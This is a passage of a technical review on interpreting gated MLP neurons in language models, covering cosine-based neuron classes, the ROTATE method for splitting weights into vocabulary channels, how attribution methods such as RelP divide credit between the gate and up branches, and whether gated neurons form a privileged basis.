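| Enrichment | 260 | 0.07% | 236 |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.24% | 604 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
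| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | none listed |

About 45 percent of OLMo-7B's neurons write to a direction they read, far more than in Llama-3.2-3B. Unconditional enrichment and depletion are rare, and most neurons in those classes are atypical, so almost no neurons have all three vectors along one line. The table also shows that fewer than 4 percent of the model's neurons have an up–down cosine below −0.5, so "depletion in late layers" mainly means that the whole distribution of cosines in those layers has moved below zero.

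The models differ most in their first layer. In Yi-6B, 68 percent of the neurons in layer 0 are conditional enrichment neurons. Their share then falls almost to zero before rising to around 25 percent in layers 11 to 17. The OLMo models have unusually many conditional depletion neurons shortly after the layers where enrichment dominates. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, they peak at 17 percent of the neurons in layer 9.

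Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these patterns correspond to stages of computation that other researchers have proposed, in which early-middle layers add related facts and attributes to the representation of a name or concept, and late layers remove attributes that the next-word prediction does not need. Their appendix lists some layer 4 neurons from OLMo-7B that fit the proposed role of early-middle layers. One activates on "Massachusetts", and two of its vectors match the embeddings of both "Massachusetts" and "Boston". Another activates on "Ireland", and all three of its vectors match the embedding of "Ireland". But Gerstner and Schütze noticed these neurons partly because each responded strongly to a particular name, and they describe most of the analysis as "quick and dirty". Counting such cases among randomly chosen conditional enrichment neurons would give better evidence.

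### What the classes add to older labels

Earlier work sorted neurons by their output vectors alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) looked for neurons in GPT-2 whose output vector affects a small set of tokens much more than the rest. It measured this by the kurtosis of the neuron's effects across the vocabulary, which is high when a few values lie far from the others. The neuron is a prediction neuron if those few values are positive and a suppression neuron if they are negative.

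With a version of this scheme adapted to gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze could assign a role to only 2,735 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons, under 1 percent. The input–output classes cover every neuron, but more than half of the neurons are in orthogonal output, the least informative class. Among depletion neurons, 124 of the 243 typical ones and 175 of the 604 atypical ones also have a prediction role or a partition role, in which a neuron promotes one set of tokens and suppresses another. Gerstner and Schütze report that most depletion neurons have one of these two roles, but by these counts that is true only of the typical ones.

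Gating also makes it harder to distinguish prediction from suppression, because the same neuron can add or subtract its down vector. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine between its gate and up vectors. They warned that this guess was not very trustworthy, and it is wrong on most tokens for the "again" neuron.

### One neuron from each class

Gerstner and Schütze studied one OLMo-7B neuron from each class. They considered only prediction and suppression neurons and generally chose the one with the highest kurtosis, so that its output would be easy to interpret. For each neuron, they listed the tokens closest to its three vectors and found its strongest activations on 20 million tokens of text.

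| Neuron | Class | cos(g, u) | cos(g, d) | cos(u, d) | Word involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | enrichment | 0.529 | 0.505 | 0.706 | "review" |
| 28.9766 | conditional enrichment | 0.476 | 0.412 | 0.598 | "well" |
| 31.9634 | depletion | −0.716 | 0.722 | −0.854 | "again" |
| 29.10900 | conditional depletion | 0.499 | −0.499 | −0.578 | "these" |
| 30.10972 | proportional change | −0.454 | 0.581 | −0.418 | "when" |
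| 29.4180 | orthogonal output | −0.027 | −0.406 | 0.067 | "there" |

The enrichment neurons are the easiest to understand. Neuron 28.4737 promotes "review" when the stream already points towards "review", for instance on the line break after an e-book description. Neuron 28.9766 promotes "well" most strongly after "Oh", in a text that continues with "well".

The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when its input vectors detect that "these" is absent and that words like "today" and "nowadays" are plausible. Gerstner and Schütze think it helps produce "these days". The orthogonal output neuron responds to "here" and "therein" and promotes "there", most strongly after "here or".

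The proportional change neuron promotes "when" if "when" is absent and the context is about time. Many of its largest activations of this kind are on "at" where "at once" would be expected. In the example text, "at" is followed by "as soon as" instead, and Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a machine paraphrased the page and replaced "once" with a synonym. The evidence for this neuron's plausible function therefore comes partly from low-quality web text.

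Small changes to the threshold would reclassify some neurons in the table. The "review" neuron has a gate–down cosine of 0.505, so a threshold of 0.51 would make it a conditional enrichment neuron. The "these" neuron has a gate–down cosine of −0.499, so a threshold of 0.49 would make it a depletion neuron. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional neurons is somewhat arbitrary and that the two kinds often behave alike.

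All six neurons come from the last four layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose ones they expected to make sense. They acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. The examples show what neurons in each class can look like, but a typical one may look quite different, especially if it is polysemantic and in an early layer.

### Double checking

Several of these neurons use two different input vectors to detect what seems to be one concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. The two vectors can detect the same concept even if they are perpendicular. For example, in two dimensions, the gate vector g = (1, 0) and the up vector u = (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with a concept along c = (1, 1).

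Perpendicular g and u make the neuron more precise. If both were (1, 0), the neuron would activate strongly throughout the half of the plane where x₁ is large and positive. When they are perpendicular, strong positive activation requires both x₁ and x₂ to be positive, which is true in only a quarter of the plane. Gerstner and Schütze offer this as an explanation for why conditional neurons outnumber unconditional ones.

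The neuron can also be active outside that quarter. If x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, the gate is open and the up reading is negative, so the neuron subtracts its down vector. Neuron 25.8607 may be an example of this being useful. All three of its vectors relate to cities, and it activates on "Paris". When the gate is open but the negative up reading does not confirm that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related meanings such as national governments, which would suit a sentence where "Paris" stands for the French government.

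Across the twelve models, most gate–up cosines are close to zero. This is consistent with double checking, but also with the two vectors being unrelated, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Showing that double checking is common would require finding a shared concept for many such pairs. Among the six case studies, Gerstner and Schütze name the "well", "these" and "there" neurons as examples of double checking, but only the "there" neuron has nearly perpendicular gate and up vectors.

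Double checking also exposes a weakness of the whole classification, which is that cosine similarity between weights is only a rough guide to similarity of meaning. If perpendicular vectors can represent the same concept, then a neuron in the orthogonal output class may write the same concept it reads. The "there" neuron comes close to this, since "here", "therein" and "there" are all words for places.

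### Counting the signs on real text

The weights do not show how often each of the four sign combinations occurs, so Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens each and counted the combinations for every neuron. For each combination, they also stored the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate reading, its SiLU value, the up reading and the activation, along with where in the texts those extremes occurred. A website shows the corresponding passages for selected neurons, and anyone can generate pages for others from the stored data in under a minute each.

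The "again" neuron has a pattern when both readings are negative, and another when the gate reading is positive and the up reading is negative. In the second case, the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The two combinations with a positive up reading have no obvious pattern, so half of the sign combinations remain unexplained even for a neuron selected for its clarity.

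Another study, *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong et al., 2025), provides some causal evidence that negative readings can matter. It examined a sparse set of neurons whose output distributions are far from Gaussian. The study's ablation mainly made the model worse at predicting the words that hold a sentence's syntax together. Small losses in individual layers added up across the model, and the ablation began to damage grammar during training as these neurons emerged.

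In GLUScope's data, neurons across OLMo-7B with a higher up–down cosine also tend to have positive gate readings less often. Gerstner and Schütze call the correlation strong but report no coefficient, and their sample code computes it for one layer. The correlation matters because the class names describe what a neuron does when its gate reading is positive. A conditional enrichment neuron with a slightly negative gate reading acts as a weak conditional depletion neuron.

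Suppose such a neuron has a gate reading of 2 on a tenth of tokens and −1 on the rest. Its SiLU value is 1.76 on the first group and −0.27 on the second, for an average of about −0.07. Its largest effects are all enrichment, but its average effect is slight depletion. The label "enrichment neuron" therefore fits its strongest activations but describes its usual behaviour poorly.

### Do gated models differ from GPT-2?

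In GPT-2, what Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons appear mostly in early layers. They found the reverse in gated models, with enrichment neurons in early layers and depletion neurons in late ones, and concluded that gated models have quite a different internal structure from older models.

Oh and colleagues' results agree for ungated models but complicate the comparison. In the largest GELU models they trained, with 405 million parameters, 83 percent of neurons write against the direction they respond to. The 16 neurons per layer with the strongest relation between input and output almost always do so, with exceptions only near the first and last layers.

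They also measured OLMo-1B, a SwiGLU model among Gerstner and Schütze's twelve. Its strongest neurons also oppose their input throughout the model except in the last layer, where they amplify it. Gerstner and Schütze's cosines suggest nearly the opposite, with neurons amplifying their input in early-middle layers and opposing it at the end.

Gerstner and Schütze compare weight vectors and report the median over all neurons. Oh and colleagues average the gradient of each neuron's activation over sample text and report on 16 neurons per layer. The two measures can have opposite signs for a neuron whose gate reading is usually slightly negative, and the GLUScope correlation suggests that neurons with enriching weights are the most likely to have such readings. The same neuron could therefore count as enriching by its weights and opposing by its average gradient. If so, part of the apparent contrast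 with GPT-2 comes from interpreting gated weights as if the gate were open.

Ablation would help to settle what the classes do. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze had only planned such experiments, to test whether conditional enrichment neurons build up concept representations and whether late depletion neurons sharpen predictions. They have since written *Weakening neurons: a newly discovered read-write functionality in transformers with outsize influence*. According to Oh and colleagues, this paper compares each neuron's cosine with those of mismatched pairs, which addresses the problem of the chance baseline. The title's "outsize influence" is a claim about effects on the model, which cosines alone cannot establish.

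### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Cosine similarity compares whole weight vectors, although most vectors mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that splits a weight vector into parts without running the model on text.

The method again uses kurtosis. Multiplying a weight vector w by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The excess kurtosis of these scores is the average fourth power of their standardised values, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, and would be about 5,000 if 20 tokens out of 100,000 had a score of 1 and the rest had 0. Avrahamy and colleagues expected vectors that encode a single concept to have high kurtosis. They checked this on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that an earlier study had linked to specific concepts. The median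 such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length as w that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens, and the second keeps v close to w. The result is a vocabulary channel. The algorithm then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search finds a different channel, and repeats this 50 times. Without the mask, nearly every search found the same channel.

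Each "rotation" is actually a single reflection. A reflection can map w to any other vector of the same length, so it does not restrict the search, and only the cosine term ties a channel to the neuron. This also explains why a second reflection made no difference in Avrahamy and colleagues' tests.

Their main example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. It activates positively on text about negation and polarity, such as code with minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Both its gate vector and its up vector have a channel for "until". These phrases align with the gate's channel but oppose the up vector's, so the neuron subtracts its down vector. This promotes "until", "wasn't" and "wait", which adding the down vector would suppress. The neuron also reads and promotes "negative" and "positive" through other channels, with the opposite sign. A cosine between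 whole vectors would combine these two functions into one number.

### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which avoids the selection problem of the case studies. They asked a language model to describe each channel from its top tokens and the passages that matched it best, so the descriptions, unlike the channels, do not come from weights alone.

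Avrahamy and colleagues ran two tests on the gate channels. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted a channel's description and 40 that did not, and the channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. For completeness, a language model saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five. For comparison, they took the features from existing SAEs that were most similar to the neuron's gate vector and described them in two ways. The table gives the better SAE result in each case.

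| Test | Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness | SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

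ROTATE did better than the SAEs everywhere, but more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. Completeness was also lower in some layers outside the main experiment, at 36 percent in layer 8 of Llama and 37 percent in layer 24 of Gemma.

The channels are fairly reproducible. Across four runs from different starting points on 50 gate vectors, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Their top tokens also mostly differ from the neuron's own. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the original gate vector. But their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, about what randomly chosen tokens would have. The ranks therefore show that the channels contain something new, but not that it comes from the neuron, for which the faithfulness scores are better evidence.

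Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the weights. They assigned each strongly activating input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, then subtracted that channel from the gate vector. The neuron's activation on those inputs fell almost to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. This is partly a result of how the inputs were assigned. Subtracting a unit-length channel v from the gate vector w lowers the gate reading w·x by (w·v)(v·x), and the inputs assigned to v are those with a larger dot product with v than with any other channel. But one channel did not have to account for nearly the whole reading.

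They inserted the down vector into a prompt that makes the model put a representation into words, and counted how often tokens from a given channel appeared. Removing that channel cut the count by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 percent on average, with wide variation. This confirms that the channel carried those tokens within the weight vector, but the test does not measure how editing the neuron changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

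In a more practical test on 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues merged the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and had a language model compare them with descriptions from other methods. On moderately strong activations, ROTATE won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons against a method that works from the neuron's strongest activations. It nearly tied with a baseline that combined top activations with top tokens on the very strongest activations, and was ahead of it elsewhere. Reading weights seems to help most on activations below the strongest, which lists of top examples cover least.

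The evidence mostly concerns open gates. Avrahamy and colleagues tested gate vectors, reasoning that the gate's activation is mostly positive. That is true of the strong activations they used, which require an open gate, but *Mixture-of-Channels* reported negative gate readings about 70 percent of the time in LLaMA-2. The gate-vector tests would miss a neuron whose most meaningful activations occur at slightly negative gate readings, as with "again".

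ROTATE is also much slower than computing cosines, taking about 6.7 hours on an H100 GPU for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It can find only concepts that line up with the vocabulary, which Avrahamy and colleagues note excludes neurons that track position or regulate the model's confidence. ROTATE may therefore miss many neurons, since Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in their GELU models act on later layers and only a few directly affect the next-token scores.

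## Dividing credit between the gate and the up branch

Comparing a neuron's weight vectors can show which directions it reads and writes, but not how much each reading contributed to a particular prediction. To measure this, attribution methods divide an output score, such as the predicted token's logit (its score before the softmax), among the components that produced it. When components are added together, each one's share can be the amount it adds. But a gated neuron multiplies its two readings, so neither adds a definite amount by itself.

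### Why a product is ambiguous

A neuron's activation is y = ab, where a = SiLU(g·x) and b = u·x. If the gate reading g·x is 2 and the up reading u·x is 1.5, then a is 1.76 and y is 2.64. Setting either a or b to zero removes the whole activation. If we credit each factor with the drop in activation when it is set to zero, the credits add up to 5.28, twice the activation.

Gradient times input, a common attribution score, gives the same result. It multiplies each factor by the slope of y with respect to that factor. The slope with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a, so each factor gets ab and the total is 2ab.

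Getting credits that add up to y requires a further rule. One candidate is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which switches the factors one at a time from a baseline to their actual values and averages each factor's effect over all orders. If the baseline is zero, switching on the first factor has no effect because the other is still zero, and switching on the second raises the product from 0 to ab. Each factor goes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ab/2.

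With a non-zero baseline (a₀, b₀), such as the values on a different prompt, switching a changes the product by (a − a₀)b₀ if a goes first and by (a − a₀)b if it goes last. Averaging gives

credit for a = (a − a₀)(b + b₀)/2

credit for b = (b − b₀)(a + a₀)/2

Let a be the gate value after its activation function and b the up-branch value, and let a₀ and b₀ be their values on a baseline prompt. We can change a first or b first, and averaging the effects over both orders gives a credit of (a − a₀)(b + b₀)/2 to a and (b − b₀)(a + a₀)/2 to b. These credits add up to ab − a₀b₀, the change in the activation. With a zero baseline, each gets ab/2, but other baselines can give an unequal split. For example, if a = 1.76, b = 1.5, a₀ = 0.76 and b₀ = 0.5, a gets 1.00 and b gets 1.26. If the gate value is the same on both prompts, b gets all the credit. The equal split therefore depends on the choice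 of baseline as well as on the averaging.

Integrated gradients moves the inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient for each input along the way, and multiplies each average by that input's total change. For the product ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, which averages (b + b₀)/2 along the line, so the formulas are the same as Shapley's. The result changes if we scale the vector x up from zero instead of scaling a and b, because SiLU is nonlinear along that path. The example neuron's gate then gets a credit of 1.47 and its up reading gets 1.17. With a gate reading of −5, the gate gets 0.18 and the up reading gets −0.23, which still add up to the activation of −0.05 despite their opposite signs.

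### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the example neuron, with a zero baseline and rounded values.

| Rule | Gate | Up | Sum | How it treats the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, on a and b | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 | credits it in full, and the up reading too |
| Half rule | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 | as an equal partner |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 2.64 | 2.64 | as a fixed setting |
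| In proportion to magnitude | 1.43 | 1.22 | 2.64 | by its size relative to the up reading |
| Integrated gradients, on a and b | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 | as growing in step with the up reading |
| Integrated gradients, on x | 1.47 | 1.17 | 2.64 | as opening along SiLU's curve |

Freezing the gate means treating a as a constant, as Golden's linear maps do. This makes sense if the gate is viewed as context that sets how much of the up reading gets through, but it gives no credit to the inputs that opened the gate. For a neuron with g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), channel 2 gets all the credit, even though the activation is zero without channel 1.

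Dividing credit in proportion to |a| and |b| has a more basic flaw. It compares the sizes of two factors, which, unlike the terms of a sum, need not be in the same units. Multiplying u by 3 and dividing d by 3 leaves the neuron's effect on the stream unchanged, but lowers the gate's share under this rule from 54 to 28 percent. The other rules give the same shares before and after.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes several ways to apply integrated gradients to components inside a network. One way moves a single component from its baseline to its actual value while all other components stay at their actual values. If we applied it to a and then to b, each would get credit for the whole of ab, so the credits would again sum to 2ab. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore divide credit for the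 same product differently.

### How RelP treats a gated layer

The half rule belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass credit backward from the output one layer at a time and try to keep the total constant. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined it with other LRP rules in a method called relevance patching. They credit the half rule partly to work on LSTM networks by Arras and colleagues (2019). At a SwiGLU neuron, RelP makes three changes to the backward pass:

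1. It treats the number that RMSNorm divides by as a constant.
2. It treats the ratio SiLU(z)/z, which is sigmoid(z), as a constant, so that SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number.
3. It halves the gradient through the product of the gate and up branches.

In code, the third change replaces the product ab with 0.5ab plus a constant equal to 0.5ab. This halves the gradients with respect to a and b but leaves the forward pass, and so the model's predictions, unchanged.

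With g·x and u·x as the inputs, ordinary gradient times input gives the example neuron a total credit of 5.91. Freezing the sigmoid lowers this to 5.28, exactly twice the activation, and halving that gives the activation itself, 2.64. Freezing the normalisation prevents the opposite error, a total that is too small. RMSNorm's output doesn't change when the stream vector doubles, so its slope along that vector is zero. If the normalisation weren't frozen, the credits of everything in the stream would sum to zero at every normalisation step.

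### Why gated layers double the credit

Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method concurrently, proved that the half rule is needed to keep the total constant. With the sigmoids frozen at values s, the neurons' activations are

h(x) = s ⊙ (W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Multiplying x by t multiplies h by t². For any function f with f(tx) = tᵏf(x), differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

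x·∇f(x) = k f(x)

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The left side is the total of gradient times input. Frozen normalisation steps have k = 1, as do attention layers with frozen attention patterns, so both preserve this total. A frozen gated layer has k = 2, so it doubles the total.

The error compounds with depth. Credit that travels back through ten gated layers is multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while credit that bypasses them through the residual stream is not multiplied. The doubling therefore changes components' relative scores, not just their scale. Halving the gradient in each gated layer removes the doubling.

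The proof assumes there are no biases, which would absorb some of the credit. It also holds for unequal splits. The gate branch and the up branch each pass back the full h(x), so any two weights that add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, keep the total constant.

The case for equal weights comes from symmetry. With its sigmoids frozen, the layer is bilinear, so the gate and up vectors play the same role. Its interaction matrix for an output direction r is

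Q = Σ_i s_i (r·d_i)(g_i u_i' + u_i g_i')/2

Suppose x is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and let c be one of these contributions. The half rule gives c the credit c'Qx. This credit consists of c'Qc, which c produces alone, and half of each interaction between c and another contribution. It is also the Shapley value of c in the frozen layer with a zero baseline.

In a bilinear layer, every s_i is 1, so the credits can be computed from the weights and x alone. For a SwiGLU layer, RelP also uses the sigmoids, normalisation scales and attention patterns computed on the input, so its scores apply to a particular prompt or are averages over prompts.

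### Shares and effects of removal

A component's share of the output can differ from the effect of deleting it. Deleting c from x lowers the frozen layer's output along r by 2c'Qx − c'Qc. If c is a small part of x, the second term is usually negligible, so the effect is about twice the half-rule credit. If c is all of x, the effect equals the half-rule credit. Ordinary gradients of the frozen layer therefore estimate the effect of deleting one small component more accurately than the half rule, which is better for dividing the whole output among components.

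The same difference appears when the baseline is another prompt. If the gate reading stays at 2 and the up reading falls from 1.5 to 1, the activation falls by 0.88, but multiplying the change in the up reading by the half-rule gradient gives a fall of 0.44. The completeness proof covers only credit measured from zero, although RelP is often used for differences between prompts.

Freezing the sigmoid also hides the effect of opening a closed gate. Suppose a neuron has an up reading of 1.5 on two prompts, but its gate reading is −5 on the first and 2 on the second. Its activation rises by 2.69 from the first prompt to the second. RelP, using the sigmoid from the first prompt, predicts a rise of 0.04. From the second prompt to the first, using the second prompt's sigmoid, it predicts a fall of 4.62 instead of 2.69.

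### Tests against activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing the component's activation with its value on another prompt, and recording the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. RelP does the same with a modified gradient. Both estimation methods take two forward passes and one backward pass.

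Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two approximations on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped and calculated the correlation of each method's scores with the activation patching results. Here are five of their eight models:

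| Model | MLP type | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | ungated | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | ungated | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | gated | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | gated | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | gated | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

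RelP was better in every case shown, and in all but one of the comparisons for attention outputs. The most striking gain, from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large, came from freezing the normalisation and the activation function. It is not evidence for the half rule, because GPT-2 has no gates to apply it to. In the gated models, RelP used all three changes together, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test it without the half rule. The correlation was much lower in the largest gated model, Qwen2-7B.

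RelP's advantage disappeared on another benchmark. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the attention heads and whole MLP layers responsible for five tasks in Llama 3.1. The benchmark's score measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. Their best version of RelP averaged 0.08, the same as a method that uses ordinary gradients, although they call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark. RelP was better on one of the two sets of science questions and worse on the other.

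### Changing the split

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) tested the half rule directly in *MambaLRP*, using Mamba models, which process text with a recurrent component instead of attention and multiply its output by a SiLU gate. They masked parts of an input in order of attributed importance and tracked the predicted class's score. They then compared masking the least important parts first with masking the most important first. A larger difference between the two means a more faithful ranking.

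| Treatment of the gate | Film review sentiment | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction, credit doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |

The half rule did best, which supports using it instead of freezing the gate. Freezing the gate did worse than leaving the doubling in place, even though it keeps the total constant, so conservation doesn't guarantee a more faithful ranking. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that the half rule works better because it preserves the direction of the gradient, whereas freezing the gate discards one of the gradient's two terms. They didn't try giving all the credit to the gate, because the recurrent branch carries information across long distances. The results may not apply to a transformer's MLP layers, because Mamba's gate multiplies the output of that recurrent branch, not a second linear reading.

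*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) varied the split in a SwiGLU transformer. The method starts with the unembedding direction of the predicted token and passes it backward through the model. At each gated neuron, it combines a gate path and an up path with weights that sum to 1. With the default weights of 0.5 each, this combination is the half rule with a frozen sigmoid. The main formula for the gate path omits the up reading, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. The method also sends credit through the queries and keys that determine attention patterns, whereas Arora and colleagues treat those patterns as constants in their version of RelP.

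They tested the split on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ranking input tokens in film reviews, and attention heads and MLP neurons on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They then removed the top-ranked items or kept only those, and measured the probability of the correct token. The score is higher when keeping the top items preserves this probability and removing them lowers it.

| Credit given to the gate | Film reviews, input tokens | IOI, heads and neurons |
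|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 90% | not reported | 153.4 |
| 80% | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 60% | 38.9 | not reported |
| 50% | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 0% (gate frozen) | 26.2 | 45.0 |

Freezing the gate was the worst choice on both tasks, which agrees with the Mamba results. The half rule was close to the best for input tokens, but on IOI it scored far below a split that gave the gate 90 percent of the credit. Jantsch and colleagues keep the half rule as a default that works reasonably well across tasks, and suggest that future work adapt the split to the task.

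The IOI scores need some caution. They exceed 100 because the full model contains components that oppose the correct token, so keeping only the top components can make that token more likely than it is in the full model. A ranking scores higher on this measure if it leaves the opposing components out, whereas the benchmark that Arora and colleagues used penalises any departure from the full model. In a separate check with the equal split, the scores of 1,024 attention heads correlated at 0.80 with exact activation patching. That check did not cover MLP neurons, and Jantsch and colleagues did not include RelP among the methods they compared.

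These experiments can show which split gives the most useful ranking for a given task and measure, but not how much of a neuron's activation belongs to its gate, because removing either factor removes the whole activation. The split also doesn't change the neuron's own score, only how credit passes to the components that feed it. So when Arora and colleagues use RelP to find circuits of neurons, the half rule affects a neuron's score only through the gated layers above it.

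## Whether gated neurons form a privileged basis

Tracing a circuit of individual neurons makes sense only if neurons are better units of analysis than other directions in the layer's vector of neuron activations. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions, which can make features more likely to align with them. We can test whether neurons form such a basis by asking which changes to the weights leave the layer's function unchanged. If we could rotate the neurons into arbitrary mixtures of one another without changing any output, the function would give us no reason to prefer one set of neurons to another.

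### Changes that leave the function alone

In a linear layer, W_down W_up x, replacing the weights with W_down R⁻¹ and R W_up for any invertible matrix R leaves the output unchanged, although each hidden unit becomes a mixture of the old ones. The same replacement generally changes the output of a GELU layer, because GELU acts on each entry of z = W_up x separately, and GELU(Rz) generally differs from R GELU(z).

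The table lists the changes that typical weights allow.

| Change | GELU | SwiGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescale an input vector and undo it in the down vector | no | up vector only | gate or up vector |
| Flip signs | no | up and down together | any two of the three vectors |
| Exchange gate and up | does not apply | no | yes |
| Rotate neurons into one another | no | no | no |

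A GELU neuron's weights have the least freedom to be rescaled or flipped without changing its output. Rescaling the pre-activation z moves it to a different point on GELU's curve, and flipping its sign changes the activation by a linear term, because GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z. In a SwiGLU neuron, SiLU fixes the gate vector in the same way, but the up vector enters linearly, so rescaling or flipping it can be undone by the opposite rescaling or a matching flip of the down vector.

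The last entry for bilinear layers is the least obvious, because these layers have no activation function. Take two neurons with gate readings a₁ and a₂ and up readings b₁ and b₂. Rotating both pairs of readings by 45 degrees gives two new neurons with activations

½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)

½(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁) = ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Adding the products of the two rotated neurons gives a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, but no weighted sum of them gives a₁b₁ alone. The rotation therefore preserves the function if the two neurons share a down vector, and changes it if they write in different directions. Eigenvectors can likewise replace neurons when we study one output direction of a bilinear layer, because that output is a single weighted sum of the products and many sets of neurons give the same sum. The full layer fixes the neurons because the same products must give the correct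 sums for many output directions at once.

Layers with special weights can have more symmetries. If two SwiGLU neurons have the same gate vector, for example, we can mix their up vectors and undo the mixing in their down vectors without changing the layer's output. Bilinear layers of realistic size might also have more symmetries, since Kruskal's theorem does not guarantee that their decomposition is unique.

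By contrast, we can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's predictions if we fold the RMSNorm gains into the neighbouring matrices and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. By this argument, an MLP layer's neurons form a privileged basis, but its output channels do not.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new GeGLU layers, starting from random weights, to imitate the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B from its inputs and outputs. A new layer with the same number of neurons as the original (10,240) learned close copies of 72.6 percent of the original's neurons. A neuron counted as a close copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the original neuron. This is evidence that the layer's function fixes its neurons, because if they could be rotated freely,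 training from random weights would not be expected to produce the same ones.

Narrower students recovered far fewer neurons. The narrowest had 1,280 neurons, enough to recover at most 12.5 percent of the original's, but it recovered only 0.9 percent. It still explained about 85 percent of the variance in the layer's output, so a network can approximate the layer fairly well with quite different neurons.

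### What privilege does not guarantee

Arora and colleagues use the definition of a privileged basis from Elhage and colleagues (2021), in which the architecture "encourages" features to align with the axes. The rotated neurons above suggest why a gated layer might do this. To write a₁b₁ in one direction and a₂b₂ in another with only two neurons, the layer must use a separate neuron for each product, because any mixture brings in unwanted terms.

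A privileged basis encourages meaningful neurons but does not guarantee them. A layer with random weights has exactly the same symmetries as a trained one, yet its neurons mean nothing. A trained layer may also use superposition to compute more products than it has neurons. The symmetry argument implies only that a statement about a neuron describes the layer's function rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Whether that statement is simple enough to be useful must be tested empirically.

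### Circuits made of neurons

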